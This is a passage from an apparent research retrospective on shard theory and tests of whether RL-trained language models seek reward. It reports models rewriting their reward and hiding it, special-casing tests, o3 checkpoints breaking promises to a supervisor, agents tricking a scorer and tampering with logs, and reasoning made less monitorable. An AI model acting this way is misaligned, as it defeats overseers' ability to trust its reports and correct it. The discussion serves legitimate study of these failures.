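Later results with steering were mixed. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared many ways of steering a model and found that prompting worked best, although better methods of training vectors later narrowed the gap. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues) tested three related methods on up to 36 models and found that the results varied substantially between models. At Google DeepMind, Turner and Mark Kurzeja trained steering vectors that raised the scores of early Gemini 1.5 models by more than 10 per cent on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. When they moved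 to an updated Gemini 1.5, prompting had improved so much that the vectors no longer beat it, and they ended the project, calling the result "largely negative". Reasoning models may be harder still to steer. *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, found that fixed vectors for errors such as base-rate neglect transferred poorly to a model trained on another model's reasoning. A forum post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, argues that capable models may learn to notice a steering vector and resist it.

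## Tests of the reward claim from 2024 to 2026

Turner's reward claim was the most widely read part of the program, and researchers outside his circle later tested it on large models. The maze network could not test it, because the mouse could get its reward only by reaching the cheese. A proper test needs a situation where the agent can get reward without doing the task, and an agent that knows enough about its own training to notice this. Experiments on language models trained by RL can meet both conditions. The ones discussed here began in 2024, about a year and a half after the founders stopped publishing theory.

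### Tampering with the reward function

In June 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. They trained a version of Claude on a series of tasks it could game in ways ranging from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then gave it a new task in which it could edit the code that calculated its own reward, to test whether the gaming would carry over.

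The paper reports that the model rewrote its reward in only 45 of 32,768 trials and tried to hide the change in 7 of them. Turner later gave the figure as 8 in 33,000. Both rates are below 0.2 per cent. A model that had not gone through the training series never tampered with its reward in 100,000 trials, so the training had a small effect.

Turner counted the result in his favour. The reward function was plainly broken and Anthropic had nudged the model towards exploiting it, but the model almost never did. That is good evidence against the most extreme fear, that a system will seize its reward whenever it can. But a model can also seek reward without touching any code, by picking whichever answer it expects a grader to like. Turner (2025) acknowledged in *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target* that nobody had experimental data on that kind of reward-seeking.

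### Training on honest answers only

The next experiment came from Ariana Azarbal and colleagues, whom Turner was mentoring. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (August 2025) tested whether a model could learn to cheat from examples of honest work. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems, each with a set of tests that included a wrong one. One problem was to find the smallest of three numbers, but a test expected 20 for the numbers 10, 20 and 0. A program can pass such a test only by special-casing, which means returning the wrong answer for that input.

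The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case, and that otherwise it would get no reward. It special-cased 28 per cent of the time.
2. They sampled ten answers per problem, selected honest ones, and removed any remaining cheats with the help of a second model and by hand. This left 146 examples.
3. They trained the model on these examples, but replaced the prompt that encouraged cheating with a neutral one.
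4. They tested it on new problems of the same type.

The trained model special-cased significantly more often than before. When the researchers left the original prompt in place during training, it special-cased less often. The likely cause is the reasoning the model wrote before each answer. In half of the examples it mentioned the tests, in 32 per cent it wrote that it intended to pass them, and in 20 per cent it pointed out that one of the tests was wrong. In the problem about the smallest number, the model considered adding a special case and then wrote the correct program.

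The policy-gradient formula shows how this can happen. Training on selected answers is roughly the same as giving the selected ones a reward of 1 and the others 0. The model's output includes its reasoning, so the quantity that training increases has two parts:

log-probability of the output = log-probability of the reasoning + log-probability of the answer, given that reasoning

Suppose a model thinks about passing the tests on 20 per cent of problems and cheats on half of those, so that it cheats on 10 per cent overall. If training makes it think about the tests on 50 per cent of problems but cheat on only 30 per cent of those, the overall rate rises to 15 per cent, even though every answer in training was honest. A model that already thinks about the tests on 90 per cent of problems has little room to do so more often, so its overall rate should fall if it cheats on a smaller share of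 those problems. These numbers are invented, but the results on other models fit the pattern. GPT-4o cheated more after training, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which started with high rates, cheated less. All three still cheated more than they did after training with the original prompt.

Several readers asked what would happen if the researchers trained on the answers without the reasoning. Azarbal agreed that this would be a valuable check. Without it, the explanation is plausible but unproven.

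Turner called the study a win for the idea that reward reinforces the computations that lead to it. He had suggested in advance that a model might generalise badly even from perfectly graded answers, and he gave himself and Pope "a bunch of points". He admitted that his prediction was less precise than the finding.

In the comments, Oliver Daniels replied that alignment researchers had worried about systems doing well in training for the wrong reasons long before 2022. He credited shard theory with shifting emphasis towards messy heuristics and the order in which a network learns things, but he thought broad claims of novelty distracted from the interesting question of how much the order matters. He suggested following the training with ordinary RL that rewards only honest answers, to see whether the cheating persisted. Another commenter thought that the result followed from how policy-gradient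 RL works, and that the good parts of shard theory basically explained policy-gradient RL to the safety community, "but it needed explaining". Daniels doubted that it had needed explaining.

A third commenter distinguished two claims that Turner had conflated. The first is that training on a correct answer makes the model more likely to repeat the reasoning it wrote down. This is almost certainly true, because the written reasoning is part of what the model trains on. The second is that training strengthens the internal computation that produced the answer. This could be false, because training makes the same words more likely in whatever way is easiest, which may use a different computation. The experiment tested the first claim, but shard theory depends on something closer to the second, which Turner himself had qualified in November 2022.

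As one reader argued, Turner deserves credit for suggesting an experiment that turned out to be interesting. But the result would not have surprised someone who knew the update rule and had never heard of shards.

### The December 2025 essay

By late 2025, developers had seen language models cheat on many coding tasks, and people were asking Turner whether this "reward hacking" refuted him. He answered that the term covered both reward-seeking and specification gaming. Reward-seeking means trying to increase the reward for its own sake, for example by overwriting the function that calculates it. Specification gaming means finding an unintended way to score well, such as hardcoding the answers to tests. He thought nearly all the observed cases were specification gaming, which the 2022 essay had not been about.

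Turner had some evidence that this distinction was not new, though it could look like an excuse, especially as he disclosed that he had drafted a post conceding that the reward essay was partly wrong. When John Wentworth objected that an AI might game the specification in Turner's plan for training it to care about diamonds, Turner did not cite the essay in reply. He cites that essay constantly, so he probably didn't think it covered the problem.

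He also warned against reading too much into models that mention reward in their reasoning. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, imitating what it has read about AI, or pursuing reward as a means to something else. Only a model that values reward for its own sake would contradict his 2022 claim.

Turner admitted one mistake. His 2022 argument that agents learn about their tasks before they learn about reward does not hold for language models, because pretraining gives them thoughts about reward that RL can strengthen. He had also come to think reward-seeking more likely for two further reasons. Models are trained on text saying that clever AIs always want reward, and might come to act that way. Giving a model chosen priorities had also proved easier than he expected, so a developer who wanted a model to prioritise reward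 could probably produce one.

He still predicted that reward-seeking would not arise spontaneously, and published two forecasts with criteria for settling them. The first would fail if a published result showed a system trained by RL that met all of these conditions:

- Given a clear choice, it picks more reward without completing the task over completing the task without more reward, more than 70 per cent of the time and in diverse situations.
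- It learned to do this from standard RL, without instructions or demonstrations that told it to maximise reward.
- It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by tampering with the reward function or deceiving the process that assigns the reward.

The second forecast was about whether such a result would hold up without the influence of training text about AI. It would be settled against him only if someone replicated the behaviour in a model trained on no text about AI, showed that it survived the removal of stereotypes about bad AIs, or credibly traced it to RL alone.

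These criteria are much clearer than anything in the 2022 essay, but the third condition makes the first forecast harder to refute than the original claim. Turner's 2022 definition of a reward optimizer depended only on what the agent chose. An agent that reliably neglected its task to satisfy a grader would have met that definition, but it would count against the forecast only if it also tampered or deceived.

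Some readers questioned whether the distinction mattered. One thought that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 wanted to "solve the task" in a sense closer to the reward than to what people intended, and that this could make RL dangerous for much the same reasons as pure reward-seeking. Another described a model that was told to make a program run faster but overwrote the timer instead, which leaves it unclear whether the timer belongs to the reward function or to the world that the function measures. A third reader defended the distinction as practically useful, because developers who expect a system to pursue reward itself should worry more about protecting the reward function and less about whether the system will learn some other goal.

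### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

Turner had said that researchers did not know how to reliably test why a model did something. Seven months later, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) offered a partial solution in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They worked at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour.

A model that wants to please its grader and a model that wants to do what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. The researchers therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. The first copy read that OpenAI's automatic grader rewarded double quotation marks in code, while the company's leadership preferred single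 ones. The second copy read the reverse. Both copies then wrote ordinary programs, and the researchers compared them:

grader gap = rate of double quotes in the first copy − rate of double quotes in the second copy

A positive gap means that the model's behavior favors what the grader wants. The documents described what each party wanted but not how an AI behaved, so the model had no described behavior to imitate. They also had to give the grader and another party conflicting preferences, because in early trials with only one party's preference, models tended to generalize that preference to everyone else.

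The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints (saved copies) from the RL run behind o3, before any safety training. They tested three coding habits and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, using 36 trained copies per checkpoint. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's advantage over each of the other three grew between the early and late checkpoints. The pairings without the grader changed comparatively little, so the model had not just become more responsive to authority in general. On two of the four main sets of tasks, though, the growth was smaller and less certain.

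The more worrying result concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, which it needed to finish its task. The table gives the percentage of trials in which it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

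Believing that the grader rewarded finishing rather than honesty multiplied the model's odds of breaking a promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. The late checkpoint broke its promise nearly as often before it read any documents, so most of the difference came from it becoming honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, had similar results.

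Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that the safety group Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. The average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points for the trained version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original, and 15 for the trained version of Kimi K2.5, compared with 2 for the original. Neither set of documents mentioned the cheats these models had learned, which suggests that training them to cheat had made them more inclined in general to satisfy the grader.

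The evidence is limited to one RL run and mostly short programming tasks, and the researchers had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably. As a check, they trained three models, each to please a known party. The method identified the right party for all three on short Python problems, but on the other three sets of tasks it indicated that the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers blamed this result more on that model's training than on the method.

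The method also can't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that a model might pursue reinforcement of each action, or want developers to deploy it regardless of its reward. The o3 results show that the model's behaviour came to depend on its beliefs about the grader, but not that the model would seize control of its reward.

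*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the shorter account of the study, reports one example that comes close to the choice Turner described in 2022. The researchers asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, while a stray block of data in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model returned 4. But this was a single case. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent of trials, well short of Turner's 70 per cent, and most of the study did not involve tampering. The study therefore doesn't refute his December forecast, but it is strong evidence against the broader expectation behind it.

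Højmark and colleagues cite related evidence from Anthropic, which found that its model Claude Fable 5 represents the grader internally, and that steering against this representation changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

### Turner's revision

In the summer of 2026, Turner wrote that specification gaming was much worse than he had expected, and that reward might in practice become a primary target for AI agents, whereas in 2022 he had expected it to be at most a secondary one. He found the o3 study "quite convincing". He didn't think the models had just picked up the idea from stories about AI, because before RL their behaviour had not followed their beliefs about the grader. He slightly overstated the finding, since the earliest checkpoint came from partway through RL and already showed a small effect. But the effect grew during training, which supports his reading.

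Turner also mentioned an incident from July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios's *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), it began with a swarm of agents cheating on a cybersecurity test. Turner first argued that the agents could not have been seeking reward, because they had tried to complete the task and had not interfered with the process that rewarded them. He then corrected himself, noting that they had aimed to tamper with the grader. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) found that the agents spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. By Turner's original reasoning, this should count as evidence of reward-seeking, but it is weak evidence because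 an agent that only wanted its task marked as solved would have had reason to do the same.

Turner still held that the definition of reward does not make it a trained system's goal, and pointed out that some people know about their own reward circuitry but do not try to activate it. He also still objected to the phrase "models get reward" and preferred the word "reinforcement", because training changes a model's parameters and the model does not experience or remember the event.

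Critics called this a retreat. One described Turner's new position as "2022 turntrout + exceptions" for models that start out thinking about reward, and another asked why he did not simply accept that strong RL naturally leads to reward-seeking. Turner replied that there were no exceptions. His account held that reward strengthens whatever thoughts lead to it, so it predicted that a model that already thinks about reward may well come to care about it. He challenged his critics to show where this account, combined with the facts about pretraining, made researchers' observations unlikely. He also said that calling reward-seeking a natural outcome of strong RL gave him no mechanism to reason with.

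A further objection came from meta-learning, in which a network learns during training how to learn from its later experience. Suppose a network must choose between two levers, only one of which gives reward, and the rewarded lever occasionally changes. A network without memory that was trained while the left lever gave reward will keep choosing left after a change until further training corrects it. A network that receives its recent rewards as input can learn in training to switch levers after a few failures, and can then do so without further changes to its parameters. This second network uses reward to guide its actions, even though it was trained with a simple policy-gradient method. Turner did not accept that such systems make reward the target by definition, but he agreed that training may reinforce models for reasoning about reward and pursuing it, and that there was some evidence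 of this.

Turner's answer to the charge of retreat is partly right. The 2022 essay allowed that an agent already thinking about reward could become more reward-driven, and it left open what would happen with pretrained models. But it also said there was no strong reason to focus on agents that primarily seek reward, and many readers would have taken that as its practical message. The account predicts little reward-seeking under one assumption about an agent's early thoughts and plenty under another, so it gets little credit for fitting the results once somebody has supplied the right assumption.

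The change matters more for shard theory's advice than for its description of minds. A tendency to please graders, active mainly on tasks that resemble past training, could be a shard, and Turner's December essay describes RL reinforcing "shards which seek out reward". But the founders had advised developers to treat reward as a chisel that need not describe the values they wanted. If a model learns to work out what its grader rewards and act on that, flaws in the grader carry over into what the model is trying to do.

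### The order of events

These results came too late to explain why Turner stopped writing theory in December 2022, or why other people's posts declined in 2023. The first experiment, in 2024, seemed to him to support the reward claim, and the strongest contrary evidence did not appear until July 2026.

Contrary results might have discouraged people from returning to the theory, but new posts were already rare before the o3 study. Favourable results didn't bring people back either. When Turner announced a win in August 2025, commenters argued about who deserved credit for the idea, and the promised account of how shards combine into an agent remained unwritten.

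## Job changes and the shift to language models

Turner moved from Berkeley to Google DeepMind within a year of his last theoretical essay, and researchers often drop a subject when they change jobs. That doesn't explain why Pope also stopped writing about shard theory, since he hadn't changed jobs.

### Who worked where

Turner (2026) recalls in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that he interned at CHAI for several summers and then became a postdoctoral researcher there. He joined DeepMind's scalable alignment team in November 2023. He explains in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (2026) that he left on 9 June 2026 because Google had signed a contract with the Pentagon that did not rule out autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

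Pope studied physics and applied mathematics before starting his doctorate in autumn 2019, according to Oregon State University's profile *The conscience of AI* (2024). He and his supervisor, Xiaoli Fern, studied how tiny changes to a film review could make a language-processing model reclassify it from positive to negative. They published that work in 2021, so Pope was working on language before shard theory existed. He was still a doctoral student in February 2024.

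| Person | 2022 | 2023 | 2024–2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Turner | Postdoc at CHAI | Postdoc (end date not found); MATS mentor; DeepMind from November | DeepMind; MATS mentor | Left DeepMind in June; independent; MATS mentor |
| Quintin Pope | Doctoral student, Oregon State | Doctoral student; MATS mentor | Doctoral student in February 2024; nothing later found | Not found |
| Lisa Thiergart | Not found | Team Shard scholar at MATS | Research lead at MIRI, then senior director at SL5 (dates not found) | Chief executive of SL5 |
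| Charles Foster | Co-author of *Shard Theory* | Not looked up | Not looked up | Not looked up |
| Logan Smith | Co-author of *Shard Theory* | Not looked up | Not looked up | Not looked up |
| David Udell | Team Shard scholar under John Wentworth | Not looked up | Not looked up | Not looked up |
| Garrett Baker | Author of the bidding framework | Not looked up | Not looked up | Not looked up |
| Rest of the maze team | Not looked up | Maze study with Turner | Not looked up | Not looked up |

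Thiergart's career shows that the theory did little to keep people together. She joined Team Shard for the third MATS cohort, when the team was developing steering vectors, and then led research at MIRI, whose view of AI risk Turner had spent much of 2022 arguing against. She now runs SL5, which works on security for advanced AI.

### Could the DeepMind job explain it?

The job began about eleven months after Turner dropped theory, so it didn't cause the switch. The reasons he gave for switching were about LessWrong and the value of theory. He might have turned to experiments to make himself more employable, but he has never mentioned such a plan.

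His job at DeepMind could still have kept him from returning to shard theory, because it mostly concerned the company's own models. After the attempt to steer Gemini, he worked from November 2024 to September 2025 on consistency training, which teaches a model to ignore irrelevant parts of a prompt. For example, the model answers "What is 2+2?" and then learns to respond the same way when the prompt adds that a maths expert usually picks 5. This is useful to a company whose chatbot flatters its users, but it has no obvious connection with shards.

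However, nothing suggests that DeepMind discouraged the subject. An undated biography from those years, the Future of Life Institute's *Alex Turner*, lists the theory of value formation in AI among his research interests, next to steering vectors. In 2024 Turner was still arguing for the theory's central idea in LessWrong comments. He wrote that alignment researchers should stop thinking about "goal slots" whose contents a designer fills in. He based this on the "bitter lesson" of AI research, the observation that methods which learn at scale eventually beat methods with human knowledge built in. So he was free to theorise in public, but he did so in comments rather than essays.

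He had time for a large project outside his research. In January 2026 he began a campaign inside Google against its sales of cloud services to the Department of Homeland Security. From late February he also tried to stop a deal with the Pentagon, which the company signed about two months later. He wrote a 25-page counterproposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms, collected about 250 signatures for a petition within a day or two, and lobbied well-known researchers at a conference in Paris. This was an emergency, unlike theory, but since he could do all of it alongside his job, he could probably have written a few essays on shards in the two years before the campaign if he had badly wanted to.

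If Turner's job had been the main obstacle, we would expect him to have returned to theory once he left. But by September 2026, he was promoting two security tools of his own. One confines AI agents to a virtual machine, and the other strips hidden characters and comments from the text they read, so that nobody can slip them instructions that their user can't see. He had also drafted a post about reward-seeking, so he was still interested in the reward claim. This is only modest evidence, because three months is a short time and he had just been through a draining dispute. But it fits the rest of his record, in which theory came second to more practical work whoever employed him.

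The job-change explanation fails more clearly for Pope, who was at Oregon State before, during and after the decline. He did not leave shard theory for a new job, at least not before 2024.

### From writing essays to mentoring

Turner and Pope took on a new role in early 2023, when both mentored scholars in the third MATS cohort. Pope told Filan that June that the program had about 50 scholars, who each worked under a mentor for roughly a summer. A mentor has to offer projects that a newcomer can finish in a few months, and it is much easier to plan an experiment on a small network within that time than a theory of how shards form coalitions. Neither founder gives mentoring as a reason for abandoning theory, and Turner had already decided to do experiments, but mentoring probably made the change harder to reverse.

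Discussion also moved out of public view. Pope told Filan that the shard theory Discord chat group had become less active because most of the related projects were now in a private Slack workspace attached to MATS. This move may explain some of the fall in public posts in 2023, but it can't explain the missing results, since the team kept publishing regularly on other topics.

The program's recruiting also favoured experiments. In October 2026, MATS's *Team Shard* still told theory-minded applicants that they might help to "formalize shard theory itself", two years after Turner first advertised that project. But its ideal candidate had a background in machine learning or a related quantitative field, experience of machine learning projects and strong programming skills, mainly in Python, and few people who fit that description will choose to spend a short fellowship on definitions.

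Team Shard was successfully training researchers, but few of them worked on shard theory. Turner reports on the team's page that Alex Cloud and Jacob Goldman-Wetzler went to Anthropic, Luke Marks went to Redwood Research, and several others joined Anthropic's fellowship program. Cloud, a statistician who had worked on reinforcement learning at Riot Games and Amazon, joined Team Shard as a scholar in summer 2024 and was co-mentoring it by the next cohort.

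### What Team Shard produced

The team's main projects after 2023 were new ways to train or inspect language models. Shard theory may have suggested some of them, but a project depended on it only if a researcher who rejected the theory could not have done the same work for the same reasons.

*Unsupervised elicitation (winter 2024).* An ordinary steering vector requires the researcher to know in advance which behaviour to look for. Andrew Mack's method removes that requirement. It searches for a small change to an early layer of a language model that produces the largest possible change in a later layer:

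choose the change c that maximises the distance between late activations with c and late activations without c

A change with large effects downstream often switches on a recognisable behaviour. Using a single prompt, the method found changes that overrode a model's safety training and others that exposed hidden "backdoor" behaviours. It would be useful to someone looking for shards, since shards are supposed to lie dormant in most situations, and to anyone testing a model for hidden faults. However, it uses no information about past rewards and can't distinguish a shard from any other dormant ability.

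*Gradient routing (summer 2024).* This method decides which parts of a network learn from which data. Each step of training is multiplied by a mask that the developer supplies:

change in a parameter = learning rate × mask × gradient

Suppose a network has two blocks, A and B, the learning rate is 0.1, and a passage about virology produces a gradient of 0.4 for one parameter in each block. With a mask of 0 for A and 1 for B, A's parameter doesn't change and B's changes by 0.04. After training, the developer can delete block B, which removes much of what the network learned about virology. The team found that the method worked even when they labelled only some of the relevant data. They also used it on an RL agent to put the parts responsible for different behaviours in different places.

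That last experiment comes closest to shard theory, since it produces an agent with separate, identifiable influences on its decisions. But a researcher who doubts that networks separate their values naturally has even more reason to impose that separation. Other researchers have since taken up the method. Cloud is the last-named author of a later paper, led by three researchers from outside the team, that uses it to deal with dangerous knowledge in AI models.

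*Robust unlearning (winter 2025).* Developers sometimes train a model to "unlearn" a dangerous ability, but a little further training usually brings it back, because the ability was only suppressed. The team trained a randomly initialised network to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. Those outputs didn't show the suppressed ability, so the new network never acquired it, and restoring it through further training was much harder. NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, selected the paper as a spotlight in 2025. The method relies on the difference between what a network can do and what it shows in its outputs, which researchers of almost any school accept.

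*Hidden reasoning (summer 2025).* Developers often avoid penalising a model for what it writes while it reasons, so that they can still check its reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The team found that penalising only the final answer can also make the reasoning less revealing, for two reasons. A model that learns to produce innocent-looking answers may start to produce innocent-looking reasoning too. Innocent-looking reasoning also tends to lead to innocent-looking answers, so training that rewards the answers reinforces the reasoning as well. The team proposed two remedies, which made the reasoning easier to monitor without hurting performance in two of three settings.

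The second cause is a good example of the founders' view that reward strengthens whatever came before it. It also follows from the policy-gradient formula alone, as does the result on honest training data that Turner counted as a success in the same summer.

This last project also has a more direct connection to the theory. ML Anthology's *Turner, Alexander Matt* lists Jacob Drori as the project's first author, and Drori wrote the 2025 proposal for defining a shard through training updates. So at least one person on the team took the invitation to formalise the theory seriously and published a plan for doing so, although the work he completed with the team was on monitoring.

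None of the four projects depends on shard theory. Their methods work equally well without it, so using them gives researchers no reason to develop the theory. A defender could fairly answer that theories often help by suggesting experiments, and that Turner's habit of asking what each update strengthens has plainly been useful to his team.

### What is a shard in a chatbot?

In his October 2024 retrospective, Turner conceded that shard theory suited chatbots, such as Google's Gemini Pro, less naturally than it suited agents.

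The founders' explanation of how shards form is hard to apply to language models. In their account, an agent starts with almost no abilities, does something that earns a reward, and gradually builds its values out of whatever was active at the time. A language model has already trained on an enormous amount of text before RL begins, and it can write as a patient doctor or an internet troll depending on the prompt. These tendencies depend on the situation, as shards do, but past reinforcement did not form them.

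Pretraining also affects what RL does next. In the simplest policy-gradient method, the average change in a behaviour's logit is:

learning rate × probability of the behaviour × (its reward − average reward)

Suppose a pretrained model attempts a task and does what the user wants 45 per cent of the time, flatters the grader 5 per cent of the time, and fails the other 50 per cent. Helping the user and flattering the grader both get a reward of 1 and failure gets 0, so the average reward is 0.5. With a learning rate of 1, the logit for helping the user rises by 0.225 on average, and the logit for flattering the grader rises by 0.025. This ninefold difference comes only from how often the model did each before RL began. If those two starting percentages were swapped, the same rewards would mostly strengthen flattery.

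A theory that predicts values from the history of rewards leaves out much of what matters in a language model. In 2026, Turner wrote that his main mistake in 2022 was underestimating the effect of pretraining. He had noted the question at the time, but he said that flagging it didn't stop it from undermining his reasoning.

He had already loosened the theory to accommodate language models. His October 2024 summary describes shards as circuits that influence decisions when certain abstractions are active, in systems trained by RL, by prediction, or by both. His example is a model that writes more positively or more negatively when a sentence is about cars. This definition easily covers chatbots, but also almost any regularity in how a model writes. Under the original version, researchers could at least look for a shard's origin in the rewards the agent had received.

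Shards are also hard to find inside a language model. In the maze network, researchers could look for channels that tracked the cheese. But a 2024 post listed on Turner's LessWrong profile reports more than 800 steering vectors for writing code, all at right angles to one another. If so many independent directions can push a model towards the same behaviour, researchers can't treat any one of them as the shard.

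Pope saw language models as much better evidence for the theory. He told Filan that the theory was supported by how much their values varied with context, and he predicted that future systems would not pursue roughly the same thing in every situation. He thought a system that did would be useless. He gave the example of a language model that its developers had trained too hard on a measure of positive sentiment, so that it turned every conversation into a description of a wedding party. When it couldn't do this, it ended the document and started a new one about a wedding.

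The story supports Pope's claim about usefulness, but it also counts against a stronger claim about training. RL did produce a single-minded model, and developers presumably didn't release it because nobody wanted it. If commercial models have many context-dependent values partly because companies discard single-minded ones, they are weaker evidence of what training naturally produces.

Pope could accept language models more readily because he was describing behaviour. He suggested that people and AI systems move from one goal to another when something in the situation or in their own thoughts triggers the change, and that researchers shouldn't attribute a goal to a whole model or to a particular brain region. On this view, nobody has to find the shards inside a chatbot, but the theory gives researchers who study the inside of networks very little to look for.

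The timing only partly supports the idea that language models drew people away. Turner's first project after he stopped writing theory was on the maze network, which learned by RL from scratch and was the kind of system the theory described. He turned to language models only after the cheese vector had worked. Pope had been studying language models since before 2022. By 2026 developers were using language models as agents that worked through long tasks on their own. Turner had expected the theory to suit that kind of system better, but neither founder is known to have resumed work on it. The theory's poor fit with chatbots is a better explanation for why it was hard to apply from 2023 onwards than for why the founders stopped.

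### Pope's case for ordinary alignment work

Filan noticed something odd about the projects that Pope described in June 2023. If shard theorists wanted AI systems to acquire values as people do, he asked, why weren't they trying to reproduce human childhoods? Pope's answer suggests that the theory had little research of its own to offer. It can be set out in five steps:

1. People acquire most of their values during their lives, by a process much like the training of a neural network.
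2. The best way to give an AI humanlike values is to copy that process, since the copy may reproduce features that nobody knew to ask for.
3. Developers of language models already use a process of this kind.
4. The remaining differences from the brain are either unimportant or better left alone.
5. Someone who accepts all this is therefore in much the same position as other researchers trying to align current models, and should choose projects as they do, by asking which risks are worst and what would reduce them most.

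One of Pope's examples for the fourth step was that the brain receives rewards throughout life, while developers usually save RL for the end of training. One group of researchers had narrowed this gap by labelling pretraining text with codes for its quality, so that users could later request good text by supplying the right code. Pope thought that a sufficiently good model would respond just as well to a carefully written prompt, so the change made little difference. He thought other features of the brain would be dangerous to copy. For example, a person can think about moral philosophy and adopt a completely new set of values without any outward sign. He preferred GPT-4, whose parameters changed only when its developers trained it on text that they could inspect.

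He added that shard theorists couldn't afford to experiment with training large language models, let alone anything close to the scale of a human brain.

The argument is weakest at its last step. Even if developers use the right kind of process, they may use it badly. People who grow up with the same kind of brain can turn out kind or cruel, and the founders themselves attribute much of the difference to what those people were rewarded for and when. Charlie Steiner had raised this problem five months earlier, when he asked how anyone would choose the training situations and the point at which an AI begins to protect its values. These are questions for shard theorists in particular, and Pope does not answer them in his argument.

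The cost of experiments doesn't fully explain the loss of momentum either. Turner's team had compared 13 small maze networks trained with the cheese in regions of different sizes. They or others could similarly have trained small networks with the rewards in different orders and measured which goals the networks learned. The results might not have carried over to language models, but they would have been evidence about a central claim of the theory. So there was distinctive work to do, and Pope's argument made it seem less urgent than it was.

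The argument does accurately describe what believers did, though. Pope's project compared a language model before and after further training, to catch changes that nobody had thought to look for. He worked on it with two MATS scholars, Roman Engeler and Owen Dudney, and an independent researcher, Jacques Thibodeau. They planned to have both models hold many conversations and to sort these automatically into groups. If each model held the same number of conversations, and 80 per cent of those that praised geese came from the retrained model, training had made the model four times as likely to praise geese. GPT-4 could then read thousands of such comparisons and report the surprising ones. Pope wanted the process to run without human help so that it could keep checking a system that repeatedly retrained itself.

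This suits someone who believes that a model has many values, any of which might shift unnoticed, but it equally suits anyone who distrusts retraining. Pope also mentioned Nora Belrose of the research group EleutherAI, who sympathised with her own version of shard theory. She was improving a method for detecting whether a language model internally represents a statement as true, and the improved method had also worked on an older type of network. Other people had invented the original method, and using it didn't depend on shard theory.

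Shard theory made Pope less worried about deceptive alignment, and he defended this view with another example about geese. Suppose a person's deepest wish is to fill the world with geese. By the logic of deceptive alignment, they should seek as much reward as possible so that their reward circuitry doesn't alter that wish. But the most rewarding experience available might be cocaine, and someone who takes a lot of it to protect their wish will probably end up caring about cocaine.

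The example doesn't settle the matter. In the founders' account, reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it. If an AI behaves well because it is thinking about how to protect its secret goal, rewarding the good behaviour could strengthen that thought. An AI in training also needs only to satisfy its developers, which needn't involve anything as disruptive as cocaine. Whether or not Pope was right, many other alignment researchers rejected his conclusion. He had begun to publish long essays about it in March 2023, according to his LessWrong profile, *Quintin Pope*.

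## The turn to general arguments for optimism

Pope's first long essay on the subject, *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, was published on 21 March 2023. It was a reply to Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, who had argued on a podcast that AI was almost certain to end humanity. Pope (2023) put the chance of doom at about 5 per cent. He introduced shard theory as his own view of alignment research, but said he was mostly explaining why he didn't think alignment was impossible with existing methods, rather than offering a new paradigm to fix the problems Yudkowsky had described.

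### Pope's essays of 2023

Part of Pope's reply to Yudkowsky came directly from shard theory. Yudkowsky had used ice cream as an example of how values go astray. Evolution gave people a taste for honey and fresh meat, and then a new food satisfied that taste better than anything in nature. Pope answered that people come to crave ice cream through the reward they get from eating it, so developers could avoid the equivalent failure by not rewarding an AI for bad actions. He admitted that this is hard when the reward comes from a learned model whose exact workings its creators don't know. He also argued that training a language model to predict text well doesn't mean it wants to predict text, which extends Turner's claim about reward to pretraining.

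Pope's other arguments needed no theory of values. Yudkowsky pictured all possible minds as a giant sphere, with human minds filling a tiny part of it. Pope thought the minds that anyone could build soon would also fill very little of the sphere, since few learning methods work well and developers mostly train on human text. He cited researchers who had trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million parameters by adjusting only 40 numbers. That is evidence that training can follow a narrow path, but not that the path leads to good values. He also thought alignment was unlike computer security, because attackers adapt to a defence that stops 99 per cent of attacks, whereas a training method that produces good values 99 per cent of the time doesn't get worse with use.

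Three weeks later, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) disputed a single argument for expecting a sharp left turn, a feared moment when an AI's abilities suddenly improve in many fields at once and the methods that had kept it aligned stop working. People who expect one often point to human history, in which abilities grew very quickly after millions of years of slow evolution.

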